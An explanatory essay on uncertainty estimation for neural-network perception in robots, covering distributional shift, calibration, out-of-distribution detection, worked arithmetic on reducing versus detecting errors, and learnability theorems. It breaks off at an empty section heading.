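# Detecting errors as well as reducing them: uncertainty estimation and the safety of deep learning in robots and other safety-critical systems

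## Background: how a trained network fails, and what its confidence means

Uncertainty estimation in deep learning means giving each output of a neural network a number that indicates how likely the output is to be right. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, which engineers set by training on examples instead of writing rules. Robots, driverless cars and medical imaging systems use such networks to interpret images, and all of these networks make mistakes. A mistake does less harm if the rest of the system is warned about it. For example, a car can slow down when its network cannot identify a patch of road. The quality of the warning depends on where the network's confidence comes from.

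### A class for every pixel

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, pedestrian or vegetation, to every pixel of an image. Cityscapes, a widely used dataset of European street scenes, has 19 classes and 5,000 images of 2048 by 1024 pixels, so a network must classify about two million pixels per image. A robot uses the result to work out where it can drive and which objects might move.

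Networks usually learn to do this through supervised training. People label the pixels of a set of images by hand. An algorithm then repeatedly runs the network on those images, uses a loss function to measure how far the outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. Afterwards, engineers measure the test error, which is the share of wrong outputs on labelled images kept out of training.

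Those test images normally come from the same collection as the training images, with the same cameras, the same cities and much the same weather. A low test error is good evidence that the network will do well on more images of that kind, but very little evidence about how it will do on anything else. Distributional shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The source domain is the setting with labelled training data, and the target domain is the shifted setting where the model has to work.

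A shift can greatly reduce a network's accuracy, and the test error on the original dataset does not show by how much. *FRIEREN* (Shen, 2025) trained a network on Cityscapes and ran it unchanged on ACDC, a dataset of driving images in fog, rain, snow and darkness with the same 19 classes. Its mean intersection over union was 81.86% on Cityscapes and 61.85% on ACDC. This measure divides the number of pixels that both the prediction and the label assign to a class by the number that either assigns to it, then averages over the classes. In the same comparison, a larger model with higher-resolution training reached 77.91% on ACDC, also without training on it, so performance after a shift depends a good deal on the model. *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data* (Williams, De Martini and colleagues, 2024) used a much smaller network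 of the sort that fits on a robot. Trained only on Cityscapes, it classified 57.1% of pixels correctly in London, 53.8% in the New Forest, a rural part of southern England, and 39.4% in the Scottish Highlands. Pixels showing things for which Cityscapes has no class always counted as errors.

### The operational design domain

Test results apply only under limited conditions, so engineers state what those conditions are. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which they designed a system and in which they have shown it to operate safely. For a delivery robot, that might be dry pavements in daylight in one town.

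But conditions change during a journey. Williams (2024), in *Learning Distributional Uncertainty Estimation for Semantic Segmentation*, a doctoral thesis at Oxford, mentions changing weather, the sun coming out, altered street furniture and kinds of moving objects the robot has not encountered before. If it starts to snow, the delivery robot can be outside its ODD without having moved.

Williams and colleagues illustrate the unknown object with a photograph of a horse on a road. Cityscapes has no class for horses, and an ordinary segmentation network segmented the animal badly. If the network assigns those pixels to a static class, the robot may drive on. If it assigns them to another moving class, the software that tracks objects and predicts their movement will treat the horse as the wrong kind of object. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (2024) reports on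 a competition that addressed this gap between training data and what a model meets in use. In one track, entrants could train only on Cityscapes. The organisers then tested their models under unexpected conditions and measured the quality of both the segmentation and the uncertainty estimates.

### How a network produces a confidence score

For each pixel a segmentation network computes one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into positive numbers that add up to one:

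$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a network with three classes, road, pavement and vegetation, gives a pixel logits of 4, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7, and dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The network's answer is "road", and the largest probability, 0.844, can serve as its confidence score. A second pixel with logits 2.0, 1.8 and 1.5 gets probabilities of 0.412, 0.338 and 0.250. The answer is again "road", but the probabilities are much closer together.

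Hendrycks and Gimpel made the largest softmax probability the standard baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). They found that it tends to be higher for correct outputs than for wrong ones, though not always. Most later methods try to improve on this baseline.

One weakness of softmax is that it compares the classes only with each other. Subtracting 10 from every logit of the first pixel, giving −6, −8 and −9, leaves the probabilities unchanged. The three probabilities must also add up to one, so none can be assigned to "none of these". A patch of horse that matches all three classes badly, but road slightly less badly than the others, can therefore get the same 0.844 as a patch of ordinary asphalt.

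The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The loss is 0.17 at a probability of 0.844 and 0.01 at 0.99, and no finite set of logits brings it to zero. Training therefore keeps widening the gaps between logits long after the answer is right, which Williams lists as a suspected cause of overconfidence. Another suspected cause is the ReLU, a very common building block of networks, which allows an input far from all the training data to receive a very large logit for some class.

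### Calibration, and the confident error

A network is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) gives the example that predictions made with 80% confidence should be correct about 80% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps. If a bin has an average confidence of 0.90 and 75% of its answers are right, its gap is 0.15.

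Recent image classifiers do not fit the finding, from experiments since 2017, that neural networks are overconfident and become more so under distributional shift. Hekler and colleagues found several of them underconfident on ordinary test images. ConvNeXt, for example, classified 86.2% of images correctly but had a calibration error of 0.094, against 0.038 for an older and less accurate vision transformer. When the researchers corrupted the images with increasing severity, the newer models' accuracy fell but their calibration improved. Some of this improvement occurred because shift raises confidence relative to accuracy, which offset the models' initial underconfidence. The pattern may not carry over to driving, since the same researchers found that on medical images the type of architecture mattered more than how recent it was.

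Temperature scaling is a simple repair for poor calibration. It divides all logits by a single number, chosen on labelled data so that confidence matches accuracy. On ordinary test images it cut ConvNeXt's calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016. Under shift it does much less. For EVA, another recent model, Hekler and colleagues found that it raised the calibration error by 0.034 at the most severe level of corruption. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that, for a satellite-image model under heavy artificial cloud, the error went from 0.400 to 0.403. The temperature came from clear images, which contain no information about cloud.

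Even a well-calibrated network may not show a robot where its errors are, because calibration describes groups of predictions. For example, a network that is right on 70% of pixels and gives every pixel a confidence of 0.70 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores are useless for finding the errors. Williams makes a similar objection to using calibration as a measure in robotics, arguing that each new image changes what the robot does next, so it matters whether the prediction for a particular region of that image is wrong. Williams also interprets the evidence on shifted data as showing that the ranking of confidence scores fails more than their scale. If wrong pixels do not reliably score lower than right ones, rescaling the scores will not separate them.

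Suppose a network classifies two pixels as road, each with a confidence of 0.97, but one of them shows the flank of a horse. Labels would reveal the error, but a robot in use has none, and the two outputs are the same. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) notes that a model that is 95% confident in a wrong class gives false assurance, and that people may never question it. An error with a confidence of 0.41 is a smaller problem because the low number is a warning. To catch the confident error, a system needs information beyond the final probabilities.

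### Kinds of uncertainty

Researchers commonly divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, and further training can't remove it. For example, a pedestrian may be so far away that they cover only four pixels, or the lens may be smudged. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limitations, and more varied training data or a better design can reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) repeats an example about a weather forecaster, who may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate it at 20% from hardly any data. The first case is roughly aleatoric and the second epistemic.

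Researchers often quantify epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty with entropy, which measures how evenly a probability distribution spreads over the classes. Suppose several networks, trained separately on the same data, classify one pixel into two possible classes. If half of them give probabilities of (1, 0) and half give (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of one bit. Each network's own prediction has an entropy of zero, so the whole bit comes from disagreement between networks and counts as epistemic. If every network instead gives (0.5, 0.5), the average and its entropy are the same, but the whole bit is present within each network's prediction and counts as aleatoric.

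The two kinds of uncertainty are harder to separate conceptually than this arithmetic suggests. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention, not a property of the data. A robot with one camera cannot reduce the uncertainty caused by the smudge on its lens, but a designer could by adding a second camera. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues that the field uses each term for several incompatible quantities. For instance, it argues that the field has confused the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data with three other things, calling them all aleatoric.

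Distributional uncertainty, which causes errors through distributional shift, fits the scheme badly. Williams and colleagues split it into uncertainty due to unknown classes, such as the horse, and uncertainty due to known classes with an unfamiliar appearance, such as a gravel road. The network may still label the gravel road correctly, but it has no correct label for the horse.

In Williams's analysis, whether uncertainty about the horse is aleatoric or epistemic depends on how the modeller sets up the task. With a fixed list of classes, no training can produce the right answer, so the uncertainty is irreducible. Adding a class for "anything else", with examples to train on, makes it reducible. The border between the two components also depends on how the labeller defines the classes. A dirt track is a known class of unfamiliar appearance if the labeller regards it as road, but an unknown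 class if the labeller considers "unpaved road" a separate class. Williams concludes that a designer may as well borrow estimation methods from either tradition.

Newer open-vocabulary segmentation models rely less on a fixed list of classes. They accept class names as text, so an engineer can add "horse" without labeling new images. They still make many errors under shift. *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation* (2026) compares eight such methods from 2023 to 2025 on three shifted driving datasets with 19 classes, and their average scores range from 27.2 to 49.6 out of 100.

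### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Two detection tasks build on these ideas and are easily confused. Misclassification detection means identifying a model's wrong outputs without labels. Out-of-distribution (OoD) detection means identifying inputs unlike the training data, whether or not the model errs on them. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most work on OoD detection concerns inputs from new classes, and a smaller share concerns inputs whose appearance has changed.

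Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, use a classifier of small images with ten classes to show that detecting out-of-distribution (OoD) inputs is a different task from detecting errors. They brightened a picture of a cat until it looked quite unlike the training images, and the classifier still classified it correctly. The same classifier misclassified an unaltered picture of a frog, which no OoD detector should reject. It is also not obvious how much an image must change before it counts as unlike the training data. At a moderate level of brightening, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, so a detector that rejected all of those images would discard about four right answers for every wrong one.

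The researchers then simulated a perfect OoD detector, which they could do because they knew which dataset each image came from. Even when all the unusual images belonged to new classes, which the classifier was bound to get wrong, the detector caught fewer than 93% of all errors in the median case. The errors it missed were misclassifications of ordinary images. It missed more when the unusual images were altered images of known classes. These were small image-classification benchmarks, and the percentages will differ for driving, but networks in general make some errors on familiar inputs, which an OoD detector does not catch.

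Many out-of-distribution (OoD) detectors rely on the internal features or logits of a trained classifier. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that these detectors end up measuring whether an input produces an unconfident prediction or an atypical internal representation, rather than whether it comes from a different distribution. This is a serious fault if the goal is to identify the distribution. It matters less for a robot, because an unconfident prediction is at least a clue to an error. Williams and colleagues accordingly judge their own methods by how well they detect misclassifications, even though they train them to deal with shifted data.

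## The argument: two ways to have fewer unnoticed errors

An unnoticed error is a wrong output that the system treats as certain, as when a network classifies the flank of the horse as road with a confidence of 0.97. Engineers can reduce the number of these errors by training the network to be wrong less often or by making the system better at recognising its wrong outputs. In the thesis section "To reduce or detect?", Williams concludes that both matter because they work "in orthogonal manners", meaning that a change in one leaves the other unchanged.

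Reducing errors widens the ODD, the conditions in which a robot can operate safely, while detecting errors lets the robot recognise that it has left the ODD. For example, the makers of a delivery robot could collect and label images of snowy pavements and train on them, or they could make sure that the robot detects when snow is spoiling its segmentation and stops.

Williams and colleagues make the same distinction between semi-supervised learning and their own method, γ-SSL. Semi-supervised learning trains a network on labelled and unlabelled images, and researchers judge it by how far the test error falls. γ-SSL also trains on unlabelled images, but its purpose is to flag the errors that remain. Williams and colleagues write that the two approaches "operate orthogonally, but both prevent unknowingly erroneous predictions". This wording is more exact than that of the thesis, where Williams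 writes that both routes reduce the error rate. Flagging a wrong pixel does not correct it, so γ-SSL's flags reduce only the rate of unnoticed errors, which semi-supervised learning also reduces.

### Why not rely on reduction alone

Labelling and checking one Cityscapes image took about 1.5 hours, so the whole dataset of 5,000 images took about 7,500 hours, or more than three and a half years of 40-hour weeks. Williams argues that reducing errors would be sufficient by itself only if the labelled images approximated every scene the robot is likely to come across.

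Some methods reduce errors with less labelling. Domain adaptation trains a network on labelled images from the source domain together with unlabelled, or very few labelled, images from the target domain. Self-supervised learning first trains a large model on a very broad collection of unlabelled images, which engineers then adapt to their task. Open-vocabulary models reduce the need for labels further. The labelling argument is therefore weaker than it was when Cityscapes appeared, but it still has some force, because showing that a robot is safe in new conditions normally takes labelled test images even if the training did not.

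Rare events are a harder problem, since nobody knows which images to collect. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues pointed out in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) that models trained on petabytes of driving data still failed in unusual road scenes. Their example is the stop sign, which can be tilted, half hidden or shown on a display of lights. A driver should sometimes ignore a stop sign, for instance when it is printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. Models have improved a good deal since 2021, but even the larger model in Shen's comparison fell well short of perfect segmentation in bad weather and darkness.

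Williams accepts that a sufficiently large model, trained on sufficiently varied data, could in theory remove all error due to distributional shift, but objects on practical grounds. No existing vision model segments every test dataset without error, and models that recognise more things tend to be much bigger. Williams compares a network with 400,000 parameters, which correctly classifies 92.74% of images in a ten-class benchmark, with one of 893 million parameters, which correctly classifies 90.05% in a thousand-class benchmark. The benchmarks differ in more than the number of classes, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much bigger a model must be to recognise more things. Training is also expensive. CLIP, a well-known general vision model, took two weeks to train on 256 graphics processors, which Williams estimates cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

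Williams expects small specialist models to stay in use for several reasons. A model fine-tuned for one kind of image may be more accurate on it than a general model. A smaller network also needs less memory, costs less to train and runs faster, which matters on a moving robot. But a specialist model performs well on only a subset of images, so its safety depends on detecting when an image falls outside that subset. Williams adds that detecting errors on such images is probably easier than avoiding them, which is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

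The case for small models holds only if detecting their errors also takes little computation. A designer who needs ten networks to find out whether one of them is wrong could have used the same computing power to run a bigger network. The amount of computation depends on the detection method. In *Self-Supervised Mask-Aware Transformers for Fault-Tolerant FBG Force Sensing* (2026), which concerns optical force sensors in surgical robots, a network that outputs its own uncertainty needed a fifth of the computation of a five-network ensemble and a thirtieth of that of Monte Carlo dropout. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network repeatedly, here 30 times, with parts of it switched off at random.

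### Four outcomes

Every output is either right or wrong, and the system marks it either certain or uncertain, which gives four possible outcomes. Let $e$ be the error rate, $d$ the detection rate (the share of errors that the system marks uncertain) and $f$ the false-alarm rate (the share of right outputs that it marks uncertain). The table gives the fraction of all outputs with each outcome.

| | Certain | Uncertain |
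|---|---|---|
| **Right** | $(1-e)(1-f)$ | $(1-e)f$, false alarms |
| **Wrong** | $e(1-d)$, unnoticed errors | $ed$, detected errors |

The rate of unnoticed errors is therefore

$$u = e(1-d)$$

Coverage, the share of outputs marked certain, is whatever remains after subtracting the two uncertain outcomes:

$$c = 1 - ed - (1-e)f$$

Selective risk, the error rate among the outputs that the system goes on to use, is $u/c$.

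Taking the logarithm of the first formula gives

$$\log u = \log e + \log(1-d)$$

The two routes are separate in that cutting either the error rate or the share of errors missed by a given proportion cuts unnoticed errors by the same proportion, whatever the value of the other. Suppose a network is wrong on 10% of pixels and the system detects 80% of those errors, which leaves 2% of pixels as unnoticed errors. Halving the error rate to 5% reduces that to 1%, as does halving the share of missed errors by raising the detection rate to 90%. Doing both, in either order, reduces it to 0.5%.

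In absolute numbers, however, each route removes fewer unnoticed errors as the other improves. Without any detection, halving an error rate of 10% removes five unnoticed errors per hundred pixels. If the system already detects 90% of errors, the same halving removes only half an error per hundred. Likewise, raising the detection rate by one percentage point lowers $u$ by only $e$ percentage points, which is very little when the network is rarely wrong. A team that measures accidents rather than ratios should therefore work next on whichever factor is easier to improve, which can change during the project.

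The unnoticed-error rate is also easy to lower in a useless way. A system that marks every pixel uncertain has no unnoticed errors, but it has no coverage either, and the robot never moves. A system that marks half its pixels uncertain at random has $d = f = 0.5$. It halves $u$, but it also halves coverage, so the pixels it uses are wrong as often as before. Selective risk, which I will write as $r$, exposes this. Dividing the two certain outcomes by each other gives its odds:

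$$\frac{r}{1-r} = \frac{e}{1-e}\cdot\frac{1-d}{1-f}$$

The network's accuracy determines the first factor, and the quality of detection determines the second. The second factor is below one only if the system flags wrong outputs more often than right ones.

This arithmetic holds for any network and any detector, but it does not imply that engineers can change $e$ without changing $d$. For example, training that removes the easily recognised errors would lower both the error rate and the detection rate. Experiments are needed to determine how the two rates change in practice.

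### The figures for London

Williams and colleagues report enough about their London test to fill in the table. A network trained only on Cityscapes was wrong on 42.9% of the pixels. γ-SSL, which also trained on unlabelled London images, was wrong on 29.7%. At the threshold that put the most pixels into either "right and certain" or "wrong and uncertain", 83% of pixels fell into those two outcomes together, and 62.5% were right and certain. Subtraction gives the rest:

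| | Certain | Uncertain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right** | 62.5% | 7.8% | 70.3% |
| **Wrong** | 9.2% | 20.5% | 29.7% |

γ-SSL thus detected 20.5 of its 29.7 points of error, a detection rate of 69%, and raised a false alarm on 11% of the pixels it had classified correctly. Coverage was 71.7%. Selective risk was 9.2 divided by 71.7, or 12.8%, so about one in eight of the pixels marked certain was still wrong.

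Unnoticed errors fell from 42.9% of pixels with the Cityscapes-only network and no detection to 9.2%, a factor of 4.7. The lower error rate accounts for a factor of 1.4 and detection for a factor of 3.2. But this comparison overstates the gain from detection, since even an ordinary network has a softmax confidence that a robot can threshold. The researchers also tested this baseline. If they ran it on the same Cityscapes-only network, as their description suggests, its figures work out to those in the second row below.

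| System and threshold | Error rate | Detection rate | Unnoticed errors | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes-only, no detection | 42.9% | 0% | 42.9% | 100% | 42.9% |
| Cityscapes-only, softmax confidence | 42.9% | 57% | 18.4% | 62.8% | 29.3% |
| γ-SSL, no detection | 29.7% | 0% | 29.7% | 100% | 29.7% |
| γ-SSL, threshold as above | 29.7% | 69% | 9.2% | 71.7% | 12.8% |
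| γ-SSL, stricter threshold | 29.7% | 85% | 4.3% | 59.1% | 7.3% |

γ-SSL made about half as many unnoticed errors as this fairer baseline. Its error rate was roughly 30% lower, and so was the share of errors it missed. About half of its advantage therefore comes from making fewer errors, although its inventors present it as a detection method. It also kept more pixels in use.

For the last row, the researchers chose a threshold by weighting unnoticed errors more heavily than false alarms. Unnoticed errors again fell by more than half, but coverage also fell, because 22% of the correctly classified pixels were now marked uncertain.

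These are best-case thresholds, found using the test labels, although Williams and colleagues report that a threshold calculated during training, without labels, did nearly as well. The network was also small. A successor in Williams's thesis, which starts from a large pretrained vision model, was both correct and certain on 69.3% of London pixels at the stricter kind of threshold, compared with 54.8% for γ-SSL. The successor's reported score implies that unnoticed errors made up at most 4.8% of pixels, so most of the improvement was in coverage.

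The formulas count every pixel equally, although some pixel errors have worse consequences for a robot than others. Williams and colleagues argue that unnoticed errors are generally worse than false alarms in robotics, because confident mistakes lead to accidents while excessive caution leads to delays. They also describe exceptions, where later stages of the system correct some of the errors that the network did not flag. A robot building a map sees each place from several viewpoints and can take a majority vote among the labels. A robot working out its position can discard matches that do not fit the geometry of the others.

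### Earlier forms of the argument

Before deep networks dominated robot vision, Oxford roboticists were already making the case for detecting errors. In 2013 Grimmett, Paul and colleagues, in *Knowing When We Don’t Know*, called good precision and recall "desirable but insufficient" for robots that make mission-critical decisions. Precision is the share of a detector's detections that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that it detects. Neither measures how confident the detector was when it was wrong. Two pedestrian detectors can have the same precision and recall even if one gives its false detections a probability of 0.55 and the other gives them 0.99.

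*Introspective Classification for Robot Perception* (Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues, 2016) uses a choice between stopping and going to explain why this difference matters. Caution protects a robot much better from its classifier's uncertain mistakes than from its confident ones. Let $p$ be the probability that the classifier gives to an obstacle in the robot's path. If a collision is nine times as bad as a needless stop, the expected loss is $9p$ for going and $1-p$ for stopping, so the robot should stop whenever $p$ is above 0.1. Suppose there is an obstacle, and the classifier gives it a probability of 0.3. The classifier's best guess, "clear", is wrong, but the robot stops anyway. If the classifier gives it 0.02, the robot drives on, and it would stop only if the designers treated a collision as more than 49 times as bad as a needless stop.

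Grimmett and colleagues therefore wanted what they called an introspective classifier, which makes mistakes only with high uncertainty and gives right answers with high certainty. Such a classifier has $d$ near 1 and $f$ near 0. They also observed that driver assistance reverses which mistake is more serious. A needless emergency stop is worse than a missed one, because the human driver can still brake if the system does not.

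Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) argued in *Introspective Perception* that their field had concentrated on minimising failures and neglected how to deal with them. Their small drone flew through dense forest using a single forward camera. Its perception system estimated depth and judged which of 78 short trajectories were free of obstacles. The researchers trained a second system to predict, from the video alone, how badly the first would judge the trajectories. They did not need people to label the flights, because a pair of stereo cameras on the drone supplied a more reliable depth map for comparison. When the predicted failure score rose above 0.5, the drone moved sideways for about three seconds at a time until the images improved.

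The two routes are separate here because the second system does not alter the first, so improving the second cannot change the drone's depth estimates. A single network that both segments and flags its errors, as γ-SSL does, has no such guarantee because both tasks use the same parameters.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, brought this division to the wider field of AI safety. They proposed that a model facing distributional shift should often perform well on the new data, and should also detect when it is performing badly so that it can act conservatively or request human input. Their example of a system that does neither is a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings, which performs very badly on noisy speech and often assigns high confidence to its wrong transcriptions.

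*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also raises an objection to relying on detection: a safety check that is itself a trained model can fail silently when the data changes enough. The detection rate, like the error rate, is measured on particular test data, so a team that measured $d$ in London cannot assume the same $d$ in the Highlands. Designers who add a detector still have to ask whether its warnings keep working in conditions where the segmentation fails.

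In *On Machine Learning and Structure for Mobile Robots*, Wulfmeier (2018) gives a reason the argument suits robots in particular. An uncertain robot can slow down, or move and collect more data, until it can tell a pedestrian from a paper bag, so it doesn't have to guess. A program that sorts a fixed set of photographs can't collect more data.

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues listed four problems for the field, including "Robustness", the ability to withstand hazards, and "Monitoring", the ability to identify them. These categories are broader than reducing and detecting errors. Robustness includes withstanding deliberate attacks, and monitoring includes searching for misuse and for hidden functions planted in a model. The categories also overlap, since under robustness they suggest giving suspicious inputs low confidence, which is a form of detection. When discussing monitoring, they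 put more weight on false alarms than the robotics papers do. Operators who receive too many warnings start to ignore them, so a high $f$ can eventually cancel the benefit of a high $d$.

### Support and objections since

Several recent papers on robots start from the need for detection. *SAFE-CHEM* (2026) calls reliable detection of failures during operation a prerequisite for using learned robot policies in safety-critical chemistry laboratories. It also requires detection to be timely, a condition that the four outcomes leave out. It criticizes some existing detectors for identifying a failure only after the robot has strayed far from normal operation, whereas a laboratory needs the warning before something irreversible happens, such as a spill. For a robot like this, $d$ should count only the errors that the system flags early enough to act on.

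The surgical force-sensing paper describes a case in which errors could not be reduced enough. Its network estimates forces from optical fibres, and a severe fracture leaves some of the information missing. The researchers found it infeasible to guarantee that every estimate would be within 0.02 newtons of the true force, and under the worst conditions only about 88% were. Setting a threshold on the predicted uncertainty let them discard the less reliable estimates, which left fewer estimates but made those more reliable. More training would not recover the signal from a broken fibre, so in that situation the designers can only choose how many estimates to use.

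*Bayesian Inverse Physics for Neuro-Symbolic Robot Learning* (2025) names two foundations for safe AI: estimating and communicating uncertainty, and learning how causes produce effects. The second is a proposal for reducing errors, because the paper attributes confident errors to networks that extrapolate from correlations in their training data. The paper supports Williams's conclusion that robots need both, but it argues this as a position and does not compare the two in an experiment.

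*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) groups methods by the cause of the distribution shift they address and matches each cause with a safety problem. It argues that researchers can often adapt methods for handling shifts to safety problems, and vice versa. This grouping does not separate reducing errors from detecting them, since a single cause of shift may call for either.

A more direct challenge is that an uncertainty estimate can itself prevent errors. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (2023) describes two uses for such estimates. First, the robot's planner can avoid actions that depend on unreliable perception, which is detection in Williams's sense. Second, because perception usually runs in stages, a later stage can give less weight to doubtful results from an earlier one. Suppose two measurements put a wall at 10 metres and 14 metres, with error variances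 of 1 and 9. A plain average gives 12 metres. Weighting each measurement by the inverse of its variance gives 10.4 metres, which will usually be closer to the truth. The robot has used the uncertainty of one component to lower the error rate of the next, without flagging anything or slowing down. Whether an estimate counts as detection or reduction therefore depends on where in the system someone measures the error.

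The same thing can happen over a longer period. Williams notes that engineers can use uncertainty estimates on unlabelled images to choose which images to label next, and that training on those images then reduces the error rate. This works only if the estimate separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, since new labels reduce only the epistemic part.

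## Whether detecting an error is easier than avoiding it

Williams claims that errors caused by distributional shift are probably easier to detect than to avoid. To avoid errors on unfamiliar objects, a network has to recognise each object, for example by telling horses, cows and sheep apart. It can detect the errors just by separating the classes it knows from everything else.

Suppose a network knows three classes, road, pavement and vegetation, and its robot may also meet horses, cows, sheep and tractors. A network that names all seven has to tell apart 21 pairs of classes. A network that labels the last four "unknown" can ignore the six pairs among them, which leaves 15. The share of pairs it can ignore grows with the number of unknown classes. With the 19 classes of Cityscapes and 1,000 unknown ones, 96% of the roughly 519,000 pairs consist of two unknown classes.

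If both networks learn from the same labelled pictures, detection cannot be the harder task, because an engineer can turn a network that names all seven classes into a detector by merging its last four outputs into "unknown". Mistaking a horse for a cow then no longer counts as an error, and every right answer stays right. But classes that were not merged together are as hard to tell apart as before. For example, the network must still separate horse from vegetation to notice a brown horse in front of a brown hedge.

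In practice, there are rarely labelled images of the unknown classes to train the detector on. Cityscapes contains some pixels outside its 19 classes, and a network could learn an extra "unknown" class from them, but they show very few of the things a robot could meet. Williams accepts that the task is still very hard because the set of unfamiliar things is enormous, and notes that detectors perform very differently depending on which unfamiliar images they train on.

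### Confusing two known classes

Detecting an error is no easier than avoiding it when a network confuses two classes it was trained to recognise, such as road and pavement. If these are the only possible answers, finding that one is wrong also identifies the right one. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), a theoretical paper on attacks and defences, treats producing an answer and checking it as equivalent in classification, where the number of possible outputs is small.

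An imperfect detector can also improve a two-class network. Suppose the network is wrong on 10% of pixels, and the detector flags 80% of those errors and 5% of the right answers. Swapping the answer on every flagged pixel corrects 8% of all pixels and makes another 4.5% wrong, so the error rate falls from 10% to 6.5%. Swapping helps whenever more than half of the flagged answers are wrong. The designers could have used the information in such a detector for classification in the first place.

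Many useful detectors are less reliable, because a warning needs less certainty than a correction. If a detector flags four in five errors but also 20% of the right answers, swapping the flagged answers raises the error rate to 20%. A robot that slows down at flagged pixels is still warned of most errors. A pedestrian who covers only four pixels is an extreme case. A network may be able to learn that four pixels contain too little information, even though nobody could name the class from them. It can then detect errors that it can't avoid, although many of its warnings will be false alarms.

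### Learning to reject objects absent from the training data

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked when a network can learn to reject unknown classes from examples of known classes alone. They extended their answer in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They used probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the standard mathematical theory of learning from examples. The learner sees labelled examples of the known classes, then receives a mixture of known and unknown inputs and has to classify the known ones and reject the rest. Out-of-distribution detection is learnable for a given set of possible situations if one algorithm approaches the lowest achievable loss in all of them as the number of examples grows.

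Their first impossibility theorem places no restriction on what the known and unknown inputs look like. No algorithm then succeeds, however much data it has, unless it has only one accept-or-reject rule to choose from, which makes the task trivial. It fails because known and unknown inputs can overlap. Suppose a certain brown patch is equally common in pictures of hedges and of horses. If horses are rare on the robot's route, the robot should accept the patch as vegetation, and if they are common, it should reject it. The training pictures contain no horses, so the algorithm cannot learn from them which rule is better.

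Fang and colleagues express this as a condition that learning requires. Let $\alpha$ be the share of unknown inputs, and let $R^{\text{in}}$ and $R^{\text{out}}$ be the losses of a rule $h$ on known and unknown inputs. For every $\alpha$, the best single rule must do as well as two separate rules, each chosen for one kind of input:

$$\inf_h \left[(1-\alpha)R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha R^{\text{out}}(h)\right] = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

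Accepting every brown patch gives no loss on hedges, and rejecting every brown patch gives no loss on horses, so the right-hand side is zero. But a single rule has to treat identical patches alike. If 30% of them show horses, the best rule accepts them all and has a loss of 0.3.

The second theorem assumes no overlap, so no input can be both known and unknown. Learning still fails if the learner's family of rules can reject any given input, can accept infinitely many inputs and has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is, is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. It is generally finite for ordinary neural networks. In standard classification, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees that learning is possible, so in this respect rejecting unknown classes is harder than telling known ones apart. Fang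 and colleagues proved similar results for AUC, the probability that a known input scores higher than an unknown one, so choosing a better threshold does not remove the problem.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthened the second theorem in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They showed that even when known and unknown inputs don't overlap, there is no guarantee that a detector can learn to tell them apart. This holds with no limit on the family of rules, and even if some situations may need far more examples than others. Any finite set of examples is compatible with infinitely many divisions of the remaining inputs into known and unknown.

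They also found assumptions that make learning possible. Suppose every unknown input is more than a distance $\tau$ from every known one. The learner can then accept whatever lies within $\tau$ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unknown input, and its false alarms become rarer as it collects more examples. If the region of known inputs also has a limited size, the number of examples the learner needs has a fixed limit. Sufficiently smooth probability distributions allow similar guarantees.

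The number of examples needed can still be impractically large. Suppose a network describes each pixel by ten features with values from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ is 0.32. Dividing each feature into ten steps makes ten billion cells, each just small enough for one example to cover. In the worst case, the rule would need an example in every cell.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks, despite the negative theorems, because the benchmark data have helpful properties such as this gap. Fang and colleagues similarly conclude that no single algorithm will work everywhere, but that detection is learnable for images that differ clearly from the known ones in both content and style. A horse may well differ this clearly, but an unfamiliar road surface that closely resembles asphalt may not.

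### Guarantees for a learner that may abstain

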